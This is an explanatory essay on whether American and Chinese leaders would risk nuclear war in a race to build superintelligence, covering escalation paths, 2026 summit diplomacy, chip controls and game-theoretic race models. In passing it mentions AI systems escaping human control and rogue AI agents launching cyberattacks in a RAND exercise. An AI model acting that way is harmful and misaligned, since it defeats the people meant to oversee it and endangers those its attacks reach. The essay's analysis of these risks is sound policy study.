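# Great-power leaders, AI races and the risk of nuclear war

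## What is being claimed about leaders, AI races and nuclear risk?

People often argue that national leaders would accept a risk of nuclear war rather than lose a race to build advanced AI. They reason that a leader who thinks losing would leave the country at the mercy of a rival with superintelligence may prefer some chance of nuclear war. They usually have in mind the United States and China, which lead in AI and have nuclear weapons.

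Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, rather than accept the prospect of a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if a state could see that its rival's best AI systems were already improving themselves at runaway speed. But they also find it hard to imagine either side going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. Both views are reasonable, and much of the disagreement about the claim is over which deserves more weight.

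### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues describe superintelligence as only a theoretical possibility, but note that many people expect AGI within a decade and that a few say it has already arrived.

The argument depends more on superintelligence than on AGI, because it requires a sudden jump in military power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if AI improved military power gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. AI that does AI research might produce a jump. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed. Even if they sped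 up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a rival six months behind would lack five years of progress at the old rate.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival or coalition could stop its holder from getting its way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the holder can also keep that position indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two sizes of lead. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower others with weapons such as cyberweapons or drones while those states' nuclear weapons still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance. Only a strategic monopoly would put a country like China or the United States fully at a rival's mercy, so the claim depends heavily on the idea that AI could neutralize a nuclear deterrent.

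Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Introducing an interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, Luisa Rodriguez says it depends on a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike of its own. This ability is called second-strike capability. To preserve it, states put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, where an attacker would struggle to find them all. Deterrence protects weak states too. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that nuclear forces make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has a minuscule economy and only 7 per cent of the United States' population and 2 per cent of China's.

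*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for this. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, D the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. If waiting means survival, striking first makes sense only when the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

If D is 100 and I is ignored, the prize has to be worth only about 11 to justify a strike with a 90 per cent chance of being clean, but 900 if the chance is 10 per cent. A secure second-strike capability pushes π towards zero, which makes waiting the sensible choice for almost any prize. The same model gives no such reason to wait in an AGI race. It assumes that the first state to reach AGI dominates completely and nobody can retaliate, and a player who waits does nothing to lower the chance of catastrophe.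 Fearon disputes the assumption of complete dominance.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to nuclear use. Two kinds of attack could start it. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and the attacker usually has time to think. Bombing a data centre two years before it could train a superintelligence would be preventive. A pre-emptive attack happens because the attacker thinks the rival is about to strike, as when a government launches its missiles on seeing enemy crews ready theirs. The attacker may have only minutes to decide. Writers on AI often don't distinguish the two terms. Katzke and Futerman, for example, write "preemptive" for attacks that are preventive in this sense.

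### Five links in the argument

The claim packs together at least five assumptions about what goes on in a leader's head.

1. The leader believes AI will be decisive. What counts here is belief, whether or not it is true. Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence for RAND, argues in the same collection as Fearon that the actual rate of progress towards AGI, and its actual consequences, matter less for stability than what decision-makers expect. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025) draws out an awkward consequence: telling officials how powerful AI may become could also give them a reason to fight over it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) contains the assertion that some key decision makers take the pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage seriously, but its examples include Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.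 Neither commands an army.

2. The leader competes rather than holds back. This doesn't follow from the first link. Katzke and Futerman start from the belief that superintelligence would be decisive and conclude that states should agree not to build it. A leader could also let someone else go first. Mueller suggests that China might be content to see the Americans win the race to AGI, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use.

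3. The leader would use force over AI, or defy a rival who threatened to. "Force" covers a great deal here, from corrupting a rival's software to assassinating its researchers or firing missiles at its chip factories.

4. The leader accepts that the force could turn nuclear. Someone might order a cyberattack precisely because it seemed too small to provoke a nuclear response. If that judgement were wrong, the leader would have run a nuclear risk without ever having accepted one.

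5. The leader expects the rival to yield, or at least to absorb the blow. Otherwise the gamble makes little sense, since (as Katzke and Futerman concede) a full-scale nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker about as badly as the rival's superintelligence would. This is the link that theories of brinkmanship, the deliberate raising of a shared risk of war so that the other side gives way, try to explain.

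Suppose each link held with probability 0.9, given that the ones before it held. The whole chain would then hold about 59 per cent of the time. At 0.6 per link the figure drops to about 8 per cent. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. The arithmetic only shows how someone can find every step fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion. (It would be a mistake to use it as a general-purpose refutation, because a leader wholly convinced of the first link might find the rest quite easy, and because some routes to nuclear danger skip links.)

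### Three ways to accept nuclear risk

The most obvious way an AI race could lead to nuclear war is through an attack on a rival's AI project. In Katzke and Futerman's account, an adversary sees an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, but doubts that a limited attack would bring full nuclear retaliation, since neither side wants nuclear war. If the attack could wreck enough data centres and chip plants to erase the American lead, the adversary might prefer the remaining risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman list cyberattacks, conventional weapons and small "tactical" nuclear weapons as possible means. They note that having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because attacking would seem safer.

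Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war unlikely overall, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader of the state that wins the race might therefore be more likely to start a war than the leader of a state that is behind.

A leader can also take on nuclear risk without ordering an attack, by continuing to race despite a rival's threat and leaving the rival to decide whether to open fire. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing towards superintelligence avoids a serious risk of great-power war only if its adversaries don't grasp what superintelligence means, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. They consider secrecy probably impossible at the necessary scale. How much risk a leader knowingly accepts by racing depends on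 how seriously he or she takes the threat. A leader who thinks the rival is bluffing knowingly accepts very little, however large the actual danger is.

In a well-known passage, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in an AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of the AI. They compare this to the reasoning behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the other side was worse than risking nuclear war. The passage supports the idea that rivalry can lead people to accept enormous risks, but it doesn't show that the same people would accept such a risk of nuclear war, where an identifiable enemy does the damage and a telephone call might still stop it.

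Another possibility is drift, in which AI worsens a crisis that nobody chose. Taiwan is the usual setting because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its disputed status already raises fears of a Chinese-American war. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to escalate into such a war. Mueller adds that once a war had begun, for whatever reason, either side might attack the other's AI industry to coerce or weaken its opponent.

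Fearon thinks it unlikely that a leader would plan a nuclear first strike in cold blood because AI had improved its chances of success. He worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis, when each side starts to wonder whether the other is about to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how AI could feed that fear. If AI-based intelligence made it easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, nuclear powers would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take more and more ambiguous warnings seriously.

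Mueller presumes that wars don't start by accident, and calls the historical evidence for that strong. He and the people who fear a drift into war can both be right, because someone may deliberately order each step, such as a blockade or a dispersal of bombers, without anyone choosing the war that results.

Each of these paths would need different evidence, because they depend to different degrees on what leaders believe about AI. A leader who attacks a rival's project must believe AI is decisive. A leader who keeps racing need only want to win and discount the other side's threats. A leader could be caught in a drift without ever having thought about superintelligence.

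### States don't decide, people do

Much of this literature is written in terms of what a state wants. Katzke and Futerman explicitly model states as rational actors that put survival first, and they adopt this as an assumption of the case for racing rather than defend it. That is fine for some purposes, but a person gives the order, and that person's interests can differ from the country's.

Fearon's example is Kim Jong Un, who plausibly cares more about keeping power than China, South Korea or the United States care about ending his family's rule, and who might launch missiles if he thought he were losing power. He is willing to run risks partly because of what would happen to him if he did. An AI race could raise a leader's personal stakes further. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain unprecedented power at home as well as abroad, so a leader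 could want to win for reasons that the citizens bearing the nuclear risk wouldn't share.

Patell and Guest also stress that a state's intentions can swing widely because leaders get replaced and change their minds, and that rivals may expect its aims to grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. A sincere promise from one president therefore offers little protection against the next. In the United States, companies have so far had the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, but other countries may not see their work as separate from the state. According to research Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the program that the British-based laboratory DeepMind used to beat the best human Go players, as a sign of American state power. A foreign leader could therefore mistake what is mainly a company's pursuit of customers for a state's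 effort to win an AI race.

### Who relies on the claim, and what the evidence is like

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this claim most heavily, because it underlies mutual assured AI malfunction, their proposal (and prediction) that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead of such threats. Patell and Guest take the claim seriously as a possibility, writing that adversaries could see the risk of nuclear escalation as "a price worth paying" to avoid a threat to their sovereignty. They place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range of opinion on preventive war and Burdette at the low end. Fearon doubts that AI would give anyone the kind of lead the argument requires.

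No leader has yet faced this choice, so all the evidence is indirect. Some of it is formal modelling, such as the first-strike formula above or RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which treats the decision whether to speed up AGI development as a game between states. Models are good for working out what follows from a set of beliefs and payoffs, but not for finding out whether any president or general secretary holds those beliefs.

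Role-playing exercises come closer to the messiness of real decisions. In one exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants acted as the committee of senior officials who advise an American president on national security, and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They spent much of their effort working out who was responsible. The exercise helps show how such a meeting might go, but the players risked nothing, and they faced rogue AI rather than a rival government about to win a race.

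The historical record, by contrast, covers real leaders who faced arms races and nuclear crises, and who decided whether to attack a rival's weapons programme, with their own countries at stake. However, none of them was deciding about AI, and no crisis between nuclear powers has yet led to nuclear war. American and Chinese leaders' own statements and actions on AI are the most direct evidence available on the first two links, but they will provide little evidence on the last three until somebody threatens force.

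## Are American and Chinese leaders racing to build superintelligence?

President Donald Trump says he wants to beat China at AI, and many of his policies fit that aim. Xi Jinping talks more about self-reliance and keeping AI under human control, and his government's main AI policy aims to get people and firms to use AI. Neither leader has clearly shown that he is trying to build superintelligence, though both countries have industries that might build it.

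Two governments can compete hard over chips, software exports and military drones without racing to build superintelligence. In an AI race, each state speeds up AI development because it fears the other will get there first. Evidence of a race therefore has to include signs of that fear on both sides, as well as money and effort.

### What American leaders say

The most explicit official call for a race came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but has no power to make policy. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Trump compared his Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research.

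In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and diplomacy and security. The administration has also promised to remove regulatory barriers and pursue "global AI dominance". A government could want all of this for ordinary economic and military reasons, without believing in superintelligence.

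Trump's talk of "super intelligence" is easy to misread because his administration now uses the term, or "SI", for AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him explaining that he prefers "super intelligence" because "artificial" suggests something fake. In the Epoch Times article *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) reports that Trump told journalists on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins". He had said the same about AI in September. The remark shows that he sees AI as a contest with a winner, but it isn't evidence that he expects runaway self-improvement or a decisive strategic advantage.

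After meeting Xi in Washington in September 2026, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News, he said the American lead was a year or more and that he wouldn't share the technology because those in the lead don't "open it up". In these remarks, he sounds more confident in the lead he is protecting than afraid of losing it.

His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, comes closer to expressing fear. Bessent said in November that the United States "must stay ahead", and that keeping American companies at the frontier was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But the danger he described was AI-based cyberattacks, a much smaller worry than falling under the power of a rival's superintelligence.

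Trump has also said that he and Xi both want "moderate" safety regulations, though he wouldn't accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

### What the American government does about chips

Chip policy is a better test of whether American leaders are racing than speeches are, because export controls cost American companies sales. Training the most capable AI takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones. Since October 2022, the American government has restricted their export to China. If a president were convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the rest, he would presumably keep those restrictions as tight as he could.

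Trump has instead let Nvidia sell China its second-tier chip, the H200, under licence. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that the American government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing. Supporters of the sales can answer that Chinese firms with access to American chips have less reason to buy Chinese ones, which holds back China's own chip industry. That strategy could help America win a long commercial contest, but it would make little sense to someone who expected superintelligence within two or three years, because Chinese developers would have the American chips when they mattered most.

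On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved in the other direction, with a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. According to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump had said that he didn't want to insult China just before going there, and in the same week he suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed.

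Any given chip rule may reflect which officials won an argument more than what the president thinks AI will do. According to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly faulted the Commerce Department for leaving a company off a trade blacklist.

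Domestic policy is no easier to interpret. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord under which the companies would police themselves. A president could sign such an accord whether or not he thought he was in a race. Early in 2025, his administration set out to dismiss every federal employee still on probation, which, according to Rendall and colleagues, removed most of the government's AI staff. A leader running a crash programme to build superintelligence would probably have exempted them.

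### What Chinese leaders say and pay for

Xi's remarks to foreign audiences are cautious. In Washington he said that AI should always stay under human control and serve people's well-being, as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports. A visiting leader gives up nothing by saying this, so Xi's statements to his own officials are probably more revealing. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should become self-reliant in AI and master core technologies such as high-end chips.

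In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out the country's main AI policy, "AI Plus". It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. A government that cared only about reaching superintelligence first would have little reason to set targets for how widely people use today's systems.

The state also spends a great deal on chips. In May 2024 it set up the third round of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. These sums show how badly Chinese leaders want to stop depending on foreign suppliers, but not what they ultimately want the chips for, since a country needs chips for cars and missiles as well as for training AI.

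Chinese buyers' response to the H200 offer is hard to reconcile with a sprint to superintelligence. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the chips because it is building its own, which he thinks are probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, China is giving up computing power now to be independent later. But Bessent was defending his government's policy, and few H200 orders don't necessarily mean little demand for chips. Chinese developers have had other ways to get computing power. Some could rent it abroad, which is why the new rule exists, and American investigators are looking into possible chip smuggling.

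Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Its leaders don't talk that way in public, and the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing. Some signs point the other way, mostly from companies. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described a path to artificial superintelligence in September 2025, and American officials and journalists took notice. A chief executive's ambitions aren't his government's in either China or the United States, although Chinese officials have more power to take them over or shut them down.

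Chinese leaders' public silence is weak evidence that they aren't racing to build superintelligence. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China remains close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. A leader in that position who wanted to win would have good reason to keep quiet, since announcing the goal would invite tighter chip controls. AI Plus is consistent with Mueller's suggestion that China might let the Americans get to AGI first and then make better use of it. It is also consistent with a government that intends to catch up and is using the commercial market to pay for the attempt.

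### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks then became part of the trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng established the dialogue and held a first session during the consultations of 20 to 23 September, China's commerce ministry said in a statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

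Both governments announced the results after Xi's state visit that week. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), similarly describes a dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits, another round in November and a channel for AI-related incidents.

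The White House said the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials kept writing "artificial intelligence". The wording itself matters little, but one government announced an agreement that the other did not fully confirm, and much the same happened in November over a more serious matter.

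Neither text limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. He said that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

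Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Two leaders could cooperate on both while each tried as hard as he could to build the best AI first. (Whether such talks lower the risk of war is a separate matter.)

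Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding. Trump spoke the same day of "joint guardrails", which slightly supports Bessent's account, but he did not say what the guardrails were.

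In a single interview, Bessent said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first commitment is much stricter. A drone that picked its own target would break it, but would comply with the second if a person had ordered the operation. Neither country's armed forces seem ready for the first commitment. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries.

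The leaders have put more in writing about nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them, and the White House published the statement at the time. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on that sentence in 1985. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin put his nuclear forces on alert.

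In 2017 Putin also made what may be the best-known statement by any leader about winning at AI, when he told Russian students that whoever led in the field would become "the ruler of the world". Nine years later, Trump says the United States and China are the only serious contenders. Putin's example shows why a leader's slogan is not enough to infer that a country is racing. Russia still matters to the risk of nuclear war, because its leader has a very large nuclear arsenal and could see someone else approach superintelligence.

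### Is the race a story told by interested parties?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, thinks the supposed race is largely a fiction. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that the narrative of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". On this view, some of these actors believe the narrative and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and stand to gain if fear of China brings them lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare them to past interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats to get policies they wanted. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation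 and slow geopolitical rivals".

AI companies may be right about China even if they have an interest in warning about it, and some of their warnings don't obviously serve that interest. ABC News notes that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in September 2026 for slowing AI development, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Someone who had invented a Chinese threat to escape regulation would be unlikely to use it in an essay asking his own industry to slow down.

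Chinese state media and commentators also described a global AI race before the September summit, claiming that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Their claim was about AI in general, so it does not contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower point about superintelligence.

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that believing in a race can cause one. Rendall and colleagues accept most of his argument but warn that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold. Suppose American officials wrongly think China is rushing to build superintelligence, and tighten chip controls. Chinese officials see this as an attempt to hold their country back, so they spend more on chips and press their companies to catch up. The Americans then point to the spending as proof that they were right. This is a security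 dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind.

Something like the first half of that cycle is already visible. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule, and Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. So far the effect has been on chips, and nobody has shown that it has changed what Xi wants to build with them.

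### What their actions reveal about their beliefs

Trump and Xi have mostly acted like leaders who think AI is extremely valuable and don't want their own country to depend on the other or fall behind it. That is a weaker belief than thinking the loser of a race would be at the winner's mercy. A leader who believed that would probably not license H200 sales to China or put trade officials in charge of talks about AI. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. If so, the way Trump and Xi have acted so far may be a poor guide to how they would act after seeing such evidence.

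So far neither leader has lost more than money, sales or goodwill through his actions over AI. Trump may have made no threats because he thinks the United States is at least a year ahead and sees no need for them. Xi might abandon his restraint if he discovered that China was about to lose the race permanently.

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump has two years left in the White House, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* points out.

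## Why would a leader race if both sides would gain from restraint?

A leader who would be glad if nobody built superintelligence might still race to build it, because he can't be sure his rival will hold back and thinks coming second would be worse than racing. Game theorists model this as either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a leader does better by racing whatever his rival does. In a stag hunt, racing is better for him only if his rival races too, so the outcome depends on trust. Most formal work on AI races is in effect about which of these games the leaders are playing, which depends heavily on how dangerous they think racing is.

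### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that the security dilemma arises because no authority above governments makes them keep their promises. A householder can bar the windows against burglars without alarming the neighbours, but weapons that a government buys for protection would usually also help it attack, so they can alarm other governments.

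In Jervis's view, the strongest force behind the dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side doesn't. A state that could survive that mistake can wait to see what its rival does. American officials disagreed about this risk when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

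Leaders could likewise disagree about how dangerous it would be to misjudge a rival's intentions on AI. A leader could expect to recover from that mistake if he thinks AI will improve military power gradually, or if he trusts his nuclear deterrent to work against a more advanced rival. He would not expect to recover if he thinks the winner of the race will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. With AI, the two kinds of preparation are hard to tell apart. A system that finds software flaws can help a government repair its own networks or break into another's, and satellite pictures of a data centre don't show what its computers are doing.

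### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both betray.

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so one who trusts the others has no reason to leave. A hunter may still leave because he fears that someone else will misunderstand the plan, give in to temptation or distrust a third hunter. Jervis adds that voicing such a suspicion makes it more likely to come true.

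Someone who leaves out a possible outcome can mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compares what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but leaves out the possibility that neither would build. It concludes that Britain should build, since the worst outcome would be for only Russia to have a railway. An official who asks only what would happen if China reached AGI first makes the same mistake, because they leave out the possibility that both countries hold back.

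### A worked example

Suppose two leaders each choose whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, that leader gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Each leader does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. So both race and get 1, although both could have had 3.

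Now suppose that whenever either side races, there is a chance *d* of a catastrophe that lowers both sides' payoffs by 10. Each side's expected payoff then falls by 10*d* in every outcome except the one in which both hold back. The table shows a leader's expected payoffs under different assumptions about the risk.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | He races alone | He holds back alone | Both race | Game |
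|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% if anyone races | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Stag hunt |
| 15% with one racer, 30% with two | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −2 | Holding back is always best |
| 5% with one racer, 30% with two | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −2 | Chicken |

With a 15 per cent risk, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, so a leader who trusts his rival will hold back. If he expects the rival to race, he should still race, because −0.5 is better than −1.5. To justify holding back, his confidence that the rival will do the same has to be greater than

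$$q^* = \frac{1}{10d}$$

At *d* = 0.15, a leader must be more than two-thirds sure that the other side will hold back before he does the same. If the risk were 30 per cent however many sides raced, he would need to be only a third sure. If the risk is below 10 per cent, no amount of trust is enough, because the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence resembles a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The catastrophe could be a war as well as an AI that escapes control, so a leader who thinks a rival might attack his AI project should include the risk of war in *d*.

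If a second racer doesn't add to the risk of catastrophe, racing is still a leader's best reply to a rival who races, however large *d* is, because he faces the same risk either way. But a second racer probably does add to the risk. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time and money for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research. If the risk doubles to 30 per cent when both race, joining in is worth −2 and holding back −1.5. A leader who believes this will hold back even if he doesn't trust his rival.

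The last row is the game of Chicken. Racing is fairly safe if only one side does it but very dangerous if both do, so each leader wants to race alone but would back down if he were sure the other wouldn't. As Jervis explains, each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm. A leader might therefore advertise his determination to race, or even feign recklessness, as in brinkmanship during a nuclear crisis.

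The numbers are invented, and different ones would give different thresholds. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 rather than 10, a risk of just over 1 per cent would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The example also assumes that neither side reacts to what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the prisoner's dilemma partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A leader who is certain that his rival will copy him is choosing between 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, even if there is no risk of catastrophe.

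### What drives the results of the formal models

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), presents the early model in this literature. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can sacrifice safety for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, every team has a reason to cut safety, and each cut encourages its competitors to cut theirs.

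A safe win is worth 1 to a team, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leading team is ahead by Δ. The safest it can afford to be is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. If it were any safer, the next team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With half the enmity it is 60 per cent. The result is so grim because, at maximum enmity, a rival's safe victory counts as being just as bad as a disaster. A team that is behind then has nothing to lose.

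Later models let a disaster be worse than losing. In RAND's model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

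$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c$$

If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the race is a coordination game with the same structure as a stag hunt. Suppose *A* is 10 and *B* is 2. If accelerating alone would cut the rival's chance of winning from 50 to 20 per cent, *c* has to exceed 2.4 before restraint can hold. If it would cut that chance only to 40 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.8. How much a government can speed up therefore matters as much as the size of the prize, though people arguing about AI races tend to concentrate on the prize. If China could soon copy an American AGI, the runner-up's payoff, *B*, would be close to *A* and there would be little reason to race.

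*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by comparing only the country that deploys AGI first with the country that comes second. Both suffer equally if the AGI causes a catastrophe, so that harm cancels out of the comparison. Each side then has a reason to deploy first even when it expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed. The same cancellation makes racing the best reply to a racer in the worked example.

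The algebra is correct, but the comparison leaves out mutual restraint, as the railway memo did. The paper's defence is that the race has already started and the rival's acceleration should be taken as given. People disagree about whether that is true of China and the United States.

The same paper shows how fear of catastrophe could make a race worse. A leader might think his own AGI would have an 80 per cent chance of being safe and his rival's only 70 per cent. If he counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, getting there first cuts his expected loss from 30 to 20, on top of anything he wins. The more he fears catastrophe, the stronger his reason to race. Both leaders can believe they are the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

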